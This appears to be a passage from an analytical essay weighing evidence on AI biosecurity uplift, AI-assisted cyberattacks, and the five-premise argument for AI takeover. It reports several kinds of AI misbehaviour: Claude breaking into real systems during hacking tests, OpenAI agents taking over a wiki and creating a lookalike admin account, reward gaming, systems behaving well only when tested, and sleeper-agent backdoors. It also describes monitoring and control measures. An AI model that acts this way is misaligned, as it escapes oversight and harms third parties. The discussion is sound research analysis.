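The results from 2025 and 2026 depend heavily on whether people worked at a computer or a laboratory bench. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Some could use several leading models and the rest had only the internet. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, but the experts had worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

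In the laboratory, novices with AI did about as badly as novices without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported what was then the largest trial of this kind. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks, without a teacher, on five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Only four people with the models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, against five without them (6.6 per cent). Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

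So few people finished that the trial provided little evidence on the main question. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models reduced success, to 2.62. Participants with models tended to get further through each task before they stopped. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but its results are compatible with a moderate effect or none.

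Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models in Hong's trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same work. Sceptics could take Hong's result as proof that hands-on skill is the real obstacle, but the models' wrong advice may also have held participants back. Nobody can tell how much the better advice would help until someone repeats the trial with newer models.

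Neither study covers the people many specialists worry about most. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed feared an amateur less than a skilled person with a grievance, who can recognise bad advice and knows what to ask. In a 2026 Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks when they had AI, against 0.37 with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, unlike the differences found in 2024, but the judges considered none of the plans fully workable. No published trial appears to have tested experts using AI in a laboratory.

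### Why developers strengthened their safeguards

AI companies changed their position in 2025, before the larger trials were complete. In December 2024, a literature review by researchers from several universities and companies concluded that current models did not "pose an immediate risk". By April 2025, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, OpenAI was saying that its models were approaching its "high risk" category, for systems that could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorism. In June, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025) reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of o3 to reach that level.

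In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. One reason was a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Trials like this had only around eight to ten participants, and a higher score doesn't mean that a plan would work. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the safeguards, but didn't say that it definitely was.

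Google DeepMind and xAI soon said much the same about their own best models. About three months after the first company changed its position, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, wrote that the companies' shared position was that their models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. He concluded that the companies had to stop extremists from misusing the models through the companies' services and from getting hold of the models themselves. Keeping the models out of extremists' hands means protecting the weights, which Khlaaf and colleagues had called futile.

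Some critics regard such warnings as advertising, but the companies that issue them also play the danger down. In 2026 a scientist named Relman, who had tested an unnamed company's chatbot, told The New York Times that he had found its "deviousness and cunning" chilling. In a reply reported by Futurism, Alex Sanderford of Anthropic said there was an enormous difference between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act, which is also the sceptics' argument. Anthropic admitted in its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 that it was "not sure" how uplift in a test translated into uplift in the real world. The companies' statements are consistent with caution under uncertainty but are weaker evidence than the trials.

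### What a small increase in risk can mean

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI system adds to what people could already do. Marcus wrote that with biological weapons "even a tiny effect could literally be world-changing". Whether he is right depends on numbers that no uplift trial measures, as an example shows. **All the figures in the table are invented.**

Suppose that ten groups worldwide seriously attempt a biological attack each decade, and that AI raises the success rate from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The average number of successful attacks per decade is the number of attempts times the success rate. The average death toll per decade is that result times the average number of deaths per successful attack.

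| Invented scenario | Attempts per decade | Success rate | Average successes per decade | Average deaths if an attack kills 10 | Average deaths if an attack kills 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 1% | 0.10 | 1 | 100,000 |
| AI helps | 10 | 1.5% | 0.15 | 1.5 | 150,000 |
| AI helps and attracts more attempts | 20 | 1.5% | 0.30 | 3 | 300,000 |
| AI helps, but screening stops half of the attempts that would have succeeded | 10 | 0.75% | 0.075 | 0.75 | 75,000 |

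If a typical successful attack kills ten people, the half-point rise in the success rate due to AI adds an average of one death every twenty years, which would hardly justify reorganising an industry. If a typical attack kills a million, the same rise adds an average of 50,000 deaths a decade, even though most decades would pass without a successful attack. Marcus compares the danger to Covid-19, so he has something like the second case in mind, while people who point to the five deaths from the anthrax letters are assuming something closer to the first.

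The last row illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument with numbers. Screening that stops half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed leaves people safer than they were before AI, because it also stops attackers who never used AI. But someone has to set up the screening, and a skilled attacker might get around it.

Trials are also a poor way to detect a rise this small. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling 1 per cent from 1.5 per cent, researchers would need nearly 8,000 people in each group. Hong and colleagues had about 77. An honest finding of "no significant uplift" therefore doesn't rule out the increase that Marcus fears.

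The choice of comparison also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by the AI company Reflection, which tested whether its new model Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model they could already use. The result was not statistically significant. The comparison makes sense for a company deciding whether one more release will make things worse. But if every company compares its model only with the latest rival, small increases can add up to a large one without any company finding that its own model added much.

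### Whether the trials changed anyone's mind

In August 2026, Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* reported that experts still "hotly debated" how large the risk was. None of the critics is known to have publicly reversed position because of the trials. Marcus was already worried in 2024, when the published results were null, so the later results gave him no reason to change. Bender, Hanna and Gebru do not seem to have discussed the trials.

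Kapoor has come closest to changing his position. He co-wrote the December 2024 review that found no immediate risk from current models, and in 2026 he and Narayanan wrote that AI "may lower some information barriers". The two statements are compatible, because the first described the models of 2024. He and Narayanan did not change their recommendations, since screening is worth having at either level of risk.

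Khlaaf has not published a revision of her 2024 argument, and she has kept writing about military AI. The RAND trial was reasonable support when she and her colleagues called the biological danger hypothetical. It is now out of date as evidence about the biological information models can provide, though no laboratory trial has yet shown a clear effect on what novices can make. Even if one did, her view of what governments should deal with first could still hold, because it depends on how to weigh the people whom armies are already killing with AI's help against a rare attack that might kill many more.

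## Cyberattacks: a forecast that critics accepted in one form and doubted in another

AI-assisted cyberattacks, unlike biological ones, were already happening by late 2026, and governments were issuing warnings about them. People had long made two forecasts about such attacks. One was that AI products would be insecure, so attackers could turn them against their users. The other was that AI would give attackers new power against any target. AI ethics critics accepted the first forecast in 2023 and often dismissed the second as marketing.

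### Insecure AI products

In their AI Snake Oil post replying to the pause letter, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the first forecast because existing chatbots already had the weakness. They also predicted that exaggerating AI's power would lead companies to lock down their models further, making security problems harder to fix.

The weakness became more serious as companies sold AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute published *Double Agents*, on how agents meant for defence increase cyber risks, along with a demonstration called "Friendly Fire". The demonstration showed that a coding agent asked to check open-source software for security holes might run an attacker's code on the user's machine. The cyber security agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also warned that companies give agents too much access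 and that agents may act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

A single demonstration is enough to show that a product is insecure, but showing that AI gives attackers new power requires comparing what they can do with AI to what they could do with older tools.

### Anthropic's claims for Mythos

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced on 7 April that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

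Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers got an equally capable model.

The technical evidence came from Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They compared Mythos with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, on flaws in the Firefox browser that its developers had already fixed. Opus 4.6 had turned these flaws into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Carlini and colleagues could say little about most of the new flaws because more than 99 per cent were still unrepaired. They admitted this made some claims "difficult to verify", and published digital fingerprints of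 the withheld documents so that people could later check that Anthropic had not altered them.

Heidy Khlaaf was unconvinced by Anthropic's claims about Mythos. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, an extract from an article in The Observer, she noted that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing automated security tools or given false-positive rates, meaning how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. She also said that by refusing even a limited release for independent evaluation, the company "simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". Ajder, another commentator in the article, thought the claims "appear to be substantial".

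An engineer would raise Khlaaf's first two objections about any security product. Programmers have used automated tools to search for flaws for years, so a count of thousands doesn't show how many of those flaws an older tool would have found. False alarms also matter, because a person has to check each report.

Carlini and colleagues had partly answered her. Many of the flaws were mistakes in how a program uses memory, and other software can check automatically whether such a flaw is real. They had not yet seen a false positive of this kind in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Their contractors also reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with Mythos's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. But that figure doesn't measure how often Mythos reported flaws that weren't real, and Mythos had already filtered the reports. Carlini and colleagues also pointed out that automated tools had missed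 one FFmpeg flaw for 16 years, but this comparison with existing tools uses a single example that Anthropic chose.

### What outside tests found

Khlaaf's third objection weakened within weeks. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos that April and called it "a step up over previous frontier models", in a passage reproduced in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On poorly defended test networks, Mythos could carry out attacks that would take human professionals days. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* adds that it could not reliably attack well-defended ones. The results support both Anthropic's claim of an advance and Khlaaf's remark to the BBC that there were "a lot of cracks" in the story of an all-powerful Mythos. The test was still less than the open evaluation she wanted,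 because a single government body ran it.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that Anthropic had invited to use the model, ran it on more than fifty of its own code repositories and called it "a real step forward". This also counts in Anthropic's favour, although Cloudflare found it hard to compare the model cleanly with earlier ones.

The code-scanning company Semgrep later published figures of the kind Khlaaf had asked for. In its *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, 80 per cent of the flaws that Mythos reported were real, but it found only 13.9 per cent of those in the test. An open-weight model did better on both measures for $4.29 a run. An older Claude model was as precise as Mythos and found 69 per cent more flaws. Semgrep has its own products to sell, and it acknowledged grading Mythos by a different method from the others. The results still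 support Khlaaf, because they show that a large total of reported flaws is a poor guide to what a tool misses.

AI Productivity reports that Mythos flagged five security flaws in the data-transfer program curl, but only one was real, and it was not severe. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, found "no evidence" that Mythos did better than the tools people had used on curl before, though one program is a small sample.

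*Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* uses Anthropic's own record to make the sceptical case. The company had already announced that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 exploitable flaws, so finding flaws was not a new ability. On a well-known security benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent and Mythos scored 83.1 per cent. But the largest gain Anthropic reported was in exploiting flaws, and the Firefox comparison showed a much bigger gap between the two models than the benchmark did.

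Other sceptics argued that Mythos was not unique. In Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, written after OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, Bruce Schneier said the Czech company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's results with a smaller, cheaper model and more sophisticated software around it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people overstated Aisle's findings. The study did not show that a cheap model could find the same flaws when simply pointed at a large program, and Aisle's researchers accepted that writing working exploits might require a model as good as Mythos.

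If Schneier is right, Anthropic's product is less special, but the danger is greater because attackers don't need access to Mythos. He concluded that limiting access was futile and that defenders needed the best models too. In October 2026, Anthropic widened access by opening its most capable models, including a later version of Mythos, to security professionals who pass its checks.

The models kept improving. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 1 December that two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaws. The agency titled its post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). This is strong evidence for the second forecast, and it comes from a public body that doesn't sell AI models.

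### The attacks of autumn 2026

Tests measure what a model can do, but attackers might not use those abilities. Before Mythos existed, the NCSC made a more modest forecast than Anthropic's. It expected that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit flaws defenders already knew about, so systems without the latest security fixes would be attacked more often.

At the start of November 2026, there was little sign of a wave of attacks through newly discovered flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expected one soon.

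Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were using automated security-testing programs with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that none of the weaknesses were "new or novel", that the programs gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agency also described the programs as "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

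The two descriptions are compatible. An attacker with such a program can do only what a patient human could, but to far more organisations at once. The security company CrowdStrike found that one Chinese group targeted more than 200 organisations in October and planted malicious software at nine of them. That success rate, below 5 per cent, would be discouraging if each attempt took a person a week. Microsoft found that another group had in several cases gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it.

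Both groups used ARTEX, a free security-testing program released in July. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. A later count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers, but the count supports Narayanan, Kapoor and Schneier's argument that restricting access to a digital tool seldom works for long.

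The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted governments, police forces and other critical organisations around the world since at least October. It named no victims and gave no count. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" incidents but did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. Like the NCSC, it thought AI programs had changed the speed of attacks but not the techniques. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets. This supports the forecast that AI would help attackers, but not the idea that AI would attack on its own initiative.

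Japan has published better numbers, though they are weaker evidence about AI. Companies there reported 830 breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold. The number of attacks may have risen less than that, because one break-in at a cloud provider can affect many client companies. Nippon.com reports that people think AI played a part in many of the breaches, but it gives no figure.

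It is easy to blame AI or hackers for too much. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that officials attributed most of that autumn's widespread American computer outages to technical faults.

The autumn attacks support the NCSC's forecast more clearly than Anthropic's. Attackers used cheap models against known weaknesses, while Anthropic had warned mainly about models that find unknown ones. Tests support Anthropic's warning, but no public evidence yet shows that such discoveries caused the rise in attacks.

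### Asking for evidence or denying the risk

Khlaaf mostly asked for evidence. Some of the later evidence favoured her and some favoured Anthropic, which suggests that she had asked good questions. She also made claims about the company's motives. In April she told The Guardian that Mythos was "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business", and in June the newspaper quoted her calling the announcement "a marketing post". She may be right about the motive, but the announcement could still be accurate. She did not deny in any of these remarks that AI helps attackers.

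Emily Bender came closer to a denial when she told the BBC that such warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", a comment repeated in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The BBC published it on 29 April, the same month the AI Security Institute substantiated part of Anthropic's claim. Bender added that companies were distracting people from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute likewise presented the decision to withhold Mythos as an example of executives calling their products dangerous to keep regulators away. Neither argument depends on what Mythos can do, so testing the model could not settle either one.

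Narayanan and Kapoor took the second forecast more seriously, and their 2026 concession about slow adoption covered cyberattacks as well as biological ones.

Khlaaf has her own reason to take AI-assisted attacks seriously. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she complains that Anthropic worries too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from current AI. The same article reports that people had already misused Claude in fraud schemes, attempts to write malicious software and the theft of Mexican government data.

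## Takeover by AI systems: the steps of the argument and where critics break it

An AI takeover would have no person behind it, unlike the hacking that governments warned about in autumn 2026, in which people used AI programs for their own ends. Almost all of the critics reject the idea of a takeover, at least for now. Benton (2026) described the fear in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, which he wrote two weeks after he left. He warned that within a couple of years people may share the world with AI agents smarter than any human, whose drives may diverge from their overseers' and whose abilities nobody can effectively constrain.

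Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. AI systems become broadly more capable than people.
2. They pursue goals over long periods.
3. Some of those goals differ from the goals of the people who build and use them.
4. Power, such as money, computers or influence over people, helps with almost any goal.
5. People fail to notice what is happening, or fail to stop it, in time.

If all five premises hold, some system will probably gain power over people against their wishes, even if it is neither conscious nor malicious. A critic needs to refute only one premise to defeat the argument. Moderate disagreement about each premise also leads to large disagreement about the conclusion. In an invented example, someone who thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of takeover at about 33 per cent, while someone who gives each premise 30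 per cent should put it at about 0.2 per cent.

### Premise 1: systems become broadly more capable than people

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argued that people who discuss the dangers of AI should first ask whether the systems work. The paper picked out 283 incidents, from a database of more than 800, in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm between 2012 and 2021. Some of the products were meant to do something impossible, such as detect criminality from a person's face. Others had engineering faults, broke down once people began using them, or lacked abilities the seller had claimed. Michigan's MIDAS software wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

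Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control of an intelligent machine "extremely premature". They thought people with this fear assumed that the industry could get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective, leaving only the difficulty of choosing a good one.

Raji and colleagues selected failures, so their cases show that institutions buy AI that doesn't work, but not how often. All the cases predate ChatGPT. Many safety researchers now have the opposite worry, that developers can't reliably get even a very capable system to do what they mean. Evidence that AI doesn't do as it is told therefore counts against the first premise only when the cause is incompetence, and otherwise supports the third.

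The history of AI is another reason for doubt. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, described how the field has swung between optimism and disappointment since the 1950s, and blamed this partly on how little researchers understand about intelligence. She gave self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as examples of technologies that had proved harder than expected, though conversational companions arrived soon afterwards.

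By 2026 the objection that AI doesn't work had become much weaker for the best models. In June of that year METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) reported that the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in its earlier tests, and that the tasks were too easy to measure the model's upper limit. But Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

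Progress has also sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

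Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but they consider "superintelligence", as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. They argue that intelligence has no agreed definition and that nobody can place mice, people and machines on a single scale of it. They think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. They see AI as another tool, so they compare the machine with a person who has AI rather than with a person alone.

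The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered these critics in 2025 for the AI Futures Project. He cited a half-serious 2017 paper that uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. Whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person depends on whether one measures length, weight or volume, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, Alexander argued, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

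Alexander is right that a word can be vague and still useful. The comparison of AI with a person who has AI is harder to answer, but it holds only if the person's AI is on their side. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in chess a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. If AI also became better than people at strategy or diplomacy, a government with AI advisers could hardly do better than defer to them, and it would be safe only if they pursued its goals. Alexander fears that two rival countries could use AI systems against each other and the systems could make a deal between themselves.

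Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argued that chance limits how well anyone can do at these tasks and that people are already near the limit. Alexander saw no reason to put the limit at the human level. He compared doing so to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing could go faster. A commenter on his essay replied that his own examples of steady improvement seemed to level off, since athletes beat old records by ever smaller margins.

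The forecasting prediction is the easier of the two to test, and the forecasting site Metaculus has compared AI systems with professional forecasters. If the systems clearly outperform the professionals, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about one of their two examples.

### Premise 2: they pursue goals over long periods

To have a "goal" in this argument, a system only has to keep choosing actions that lead to some result and try another way when the first fails. A chess program has a goal in this sense, but only until the game ends.

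For years critics could say that language models lost track of any long task. METR's best-known measurement estimates how long a task a model can complete about half the time, with length measured as the time a skilled person would need. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objected that the tasks were tidier than real work. None of the models then tested succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time on the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but Mythos 5's poor choices in open-ended research suggest that the objection still has some force.

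Another objection is that words like "goal" mislead people into seeing a mind. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, complained that calling agents "rogue" unhelpfully treats software as human. He then described OpenAI agents that had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on their tasks. One account they created had a username that looked like the administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in place of a nearly identical Latin one.

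Moody's objection to the word "rogue" doesn't affect the premise, even if it is right. The agents found an unapproved way to coordinate and kept using it, which is enough to count as "pursuing a goal" here. The wiki doesn't show that an agent would pursue one goal for months or years. But companies have a strong commercial reason to build agents that can, because an agent that finishes a long project is worth more than one that needs new instructions every hour.

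### Premise 3: some of those goals differ from ours

The most famous example of a misaligned goal is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment associated with Bostrom. A company tells an AI system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that more money and factories would let it make more paperclips. It also works out that it would make fewer if people switched it off, so it stops them from doing so. Eventually it turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including what people need to live.

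The paperclip example is hard to believe because the machine is clever enough to outwit humanity but takes its order so literally. Language models have made the example seem even less plausible, since any good chatbot can infer that a company asking for paperclips doesn't want the oceans used as raw material.

The usual answer is that a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. Developers reward some of a language model's outputs in training rather than writing a goal into it, and the model comes to behave in whatever way earned the reward. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to finish the race, but it earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it learned to circle in one place and hit the same targets again and again. It did this because the score differed from what the designers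 cared about, not because it misunderstood an order, since nobody had given it one in words.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that agents built to maximise a single score will be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. This describes the boat well, which failed obviously. Failure is harder to see when the score is a person's approval, because work that only looks good may score as high as work that is good. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has merely taught the models to game the tests.

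There is plenty of evidence that models sometimes pursue the wrong thing, but much less that any model has a lasting goal that would lead it to seize power. Incidents in 2026 show how hard such cases are to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of its hacking ability. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected the test to the internet.

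*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic blamed this mistake, rather than misaligned goals, in a letter to Congress and then walked the letter back. The original explanation was plausible for the break-ins themselves, since the tests had asked Claude to hack something. But it is less reassuring about how well a model checks whether it is in a simulation before it does damage.

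### Premise 4: power helps with almost any goal

Hinton expects a capable agent to try to survive regardless of its task, while Melanie Mitchell doubts that a machine told to fetch coffee would start by gathering power. Both can be right, because how useful power is depends on the goal.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. Suppose the robot scores 1 if it brings back a box and 0 if it doesn't, and nothing else affects its score. Suppose also that walking in and paying works 95 per cent of the time, and that first breaking into the shop's computer to make sure a box is in stock raises this to 97 per cent. (The numbers are invented.) The robot will break in to gain two percentage points, because the crime doesn't lower its score.

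If the robot's designers subtract 0.05 from the score of any plan that involves a break-in, the criminal plan scores 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92 and the honest one scores 0.95, so the robot chooses the honest plan and pays. Mitchell's coffee errand is similarly safe because the person running it cares about many things besides coffee.

The same penalty might not restrain a paperclip maximiser, because its score is the number of paperclips, with no upper limit. A penalty of 1,000 paperclips would deter it from stealing a box, but not from seizing a factory that makes a million. Designers could make the penalty larger, but they would have to foresee every kind of harm they wanted to penalise and ensure the system couldn't hide it from them.

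The premise is therefore weak for small errands but strong for open-ended goals, such as raising a company's profits or winning a war. Companies and armies already have such goals and will be tempted to hand them to machines. Critics who think firms gather power in pursuit of profit should find this premise easier to accept than most people do.

### Premise 5: people fail to notice or stop it in time

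Narayanan and Kapoor describe a chain in which greater capability gives AI systems more power, and power leads to a loss of control. They make most of their case against takeover at the first step. Many safety researchers doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they try to make sure the systems would use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from gaining it.

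Some of their methods come from ordinary engineering, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, stopping it automatically when it crosses a preset limit, or having a simpler and more reliable program monitor it. They also rely on organisations giving a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so an over-literal or reckless one should fail early. An organisation would send a robot that stole paperclips back to the workshop long before letting it run a factory. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind.

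Alexander's first answer was that organisations often skip the filter. In July 2025 xAI released an update to Grok that led the chatbot to call itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Around the same time, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Alexander argued that the boldest users, rather than the most careful ones, determine how fast AI spreads. He also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor had explicitly left military AI out of their analysis. Armies are among the organisations most likely to give AI power before anyone has tested it thoroughly.

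An organisation that always applied the filter could still be fooled by a system that behaves well only during testing. For example, a paperclip company might put three robots on trial. The first takes orders too literally, steals a box in its first week and is scrapped. The second does what its owners intend. The third pursues some other goal, but it can recognise a trial and behaves perfectly during one, because a robot that misbehaves in a trial is not put to work.

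The second and third robots have the same spotless record. If both are certain to pass every trial, the owners can't tell them apart by running another thousand. Because the filter worked on the first robot, the owners may trust the third more than they should.

How much this matters depends on how well the third robot can recognise a trial. If it mistakes one trial in ten for the real job and misbehaves, its chance of passing 50 trials is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent, so the filter almost always catches it. If it makes that mistake only once in a thousand trials, it passes all 50 about 95 per cent of the time. The owners can improve their odds by making the trials more realistic, but a trial in which the robot really could seize the factory would no longer be low-stakes.

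Such a system wouldn't need to have plotted from the beginning, because developers could produce one by accident if they rewarded good behaviour only in situations that looked like tests. *Sleeper Agents* describes a similar model, built on purpose, whose hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, though this doesn't show that one would arise by itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is in a test, may be more common than the company believes. METR (2026) had raised the same concern in March about tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

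Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this difficulty and call deception an important engineering problem. They argue that developers have advantages over a deceptive system because developers can look inside it, use other AI systems to catch it, and add further defences in case it gets past the first. The tools for detecting deception also improve as AI does.

Deception could be an engineering problem and still be too difficult for engineers to solve before they need to. Cotra describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent, with no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine the people in charge of it. Engineers also usually learn from failures, but when a system successfully deceives its testers, they don't see that it has failed.

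Alexander compares the problem with espionage. Ordinary computer security works because the defenders know which programs they can trust and because most attackers give up when the work gets too hard. An intelligence agency can't assume either, so besides securing its computers, it checks that its own staff aren't working for the enemy. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that monitoring and access limits are valuable while AI is close to human level, partly because they provide more time, but he doubts that they would work against a much more capable system.

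The incidents of 2026 suggest how quickly developers notice trouble. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three of its four break-ins. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, in a set of records it had missed. It then searched about 481 million records. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found nothing else as serious. According to Moody, OpenAI knew about the wiki many months before it told the public.

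The companies found these incidents, and nobody lost control of anything important, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But one company took about seven months to notice a case, even though it was recording what its model did. That would be far too slow if a system were gaining power in the meantime.

### METR's review of the risk at Anthropic

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that the company raised its rating to "low" in August 2026. Anthropic argued that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped notice,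 and that its precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment had gone unnoticed.

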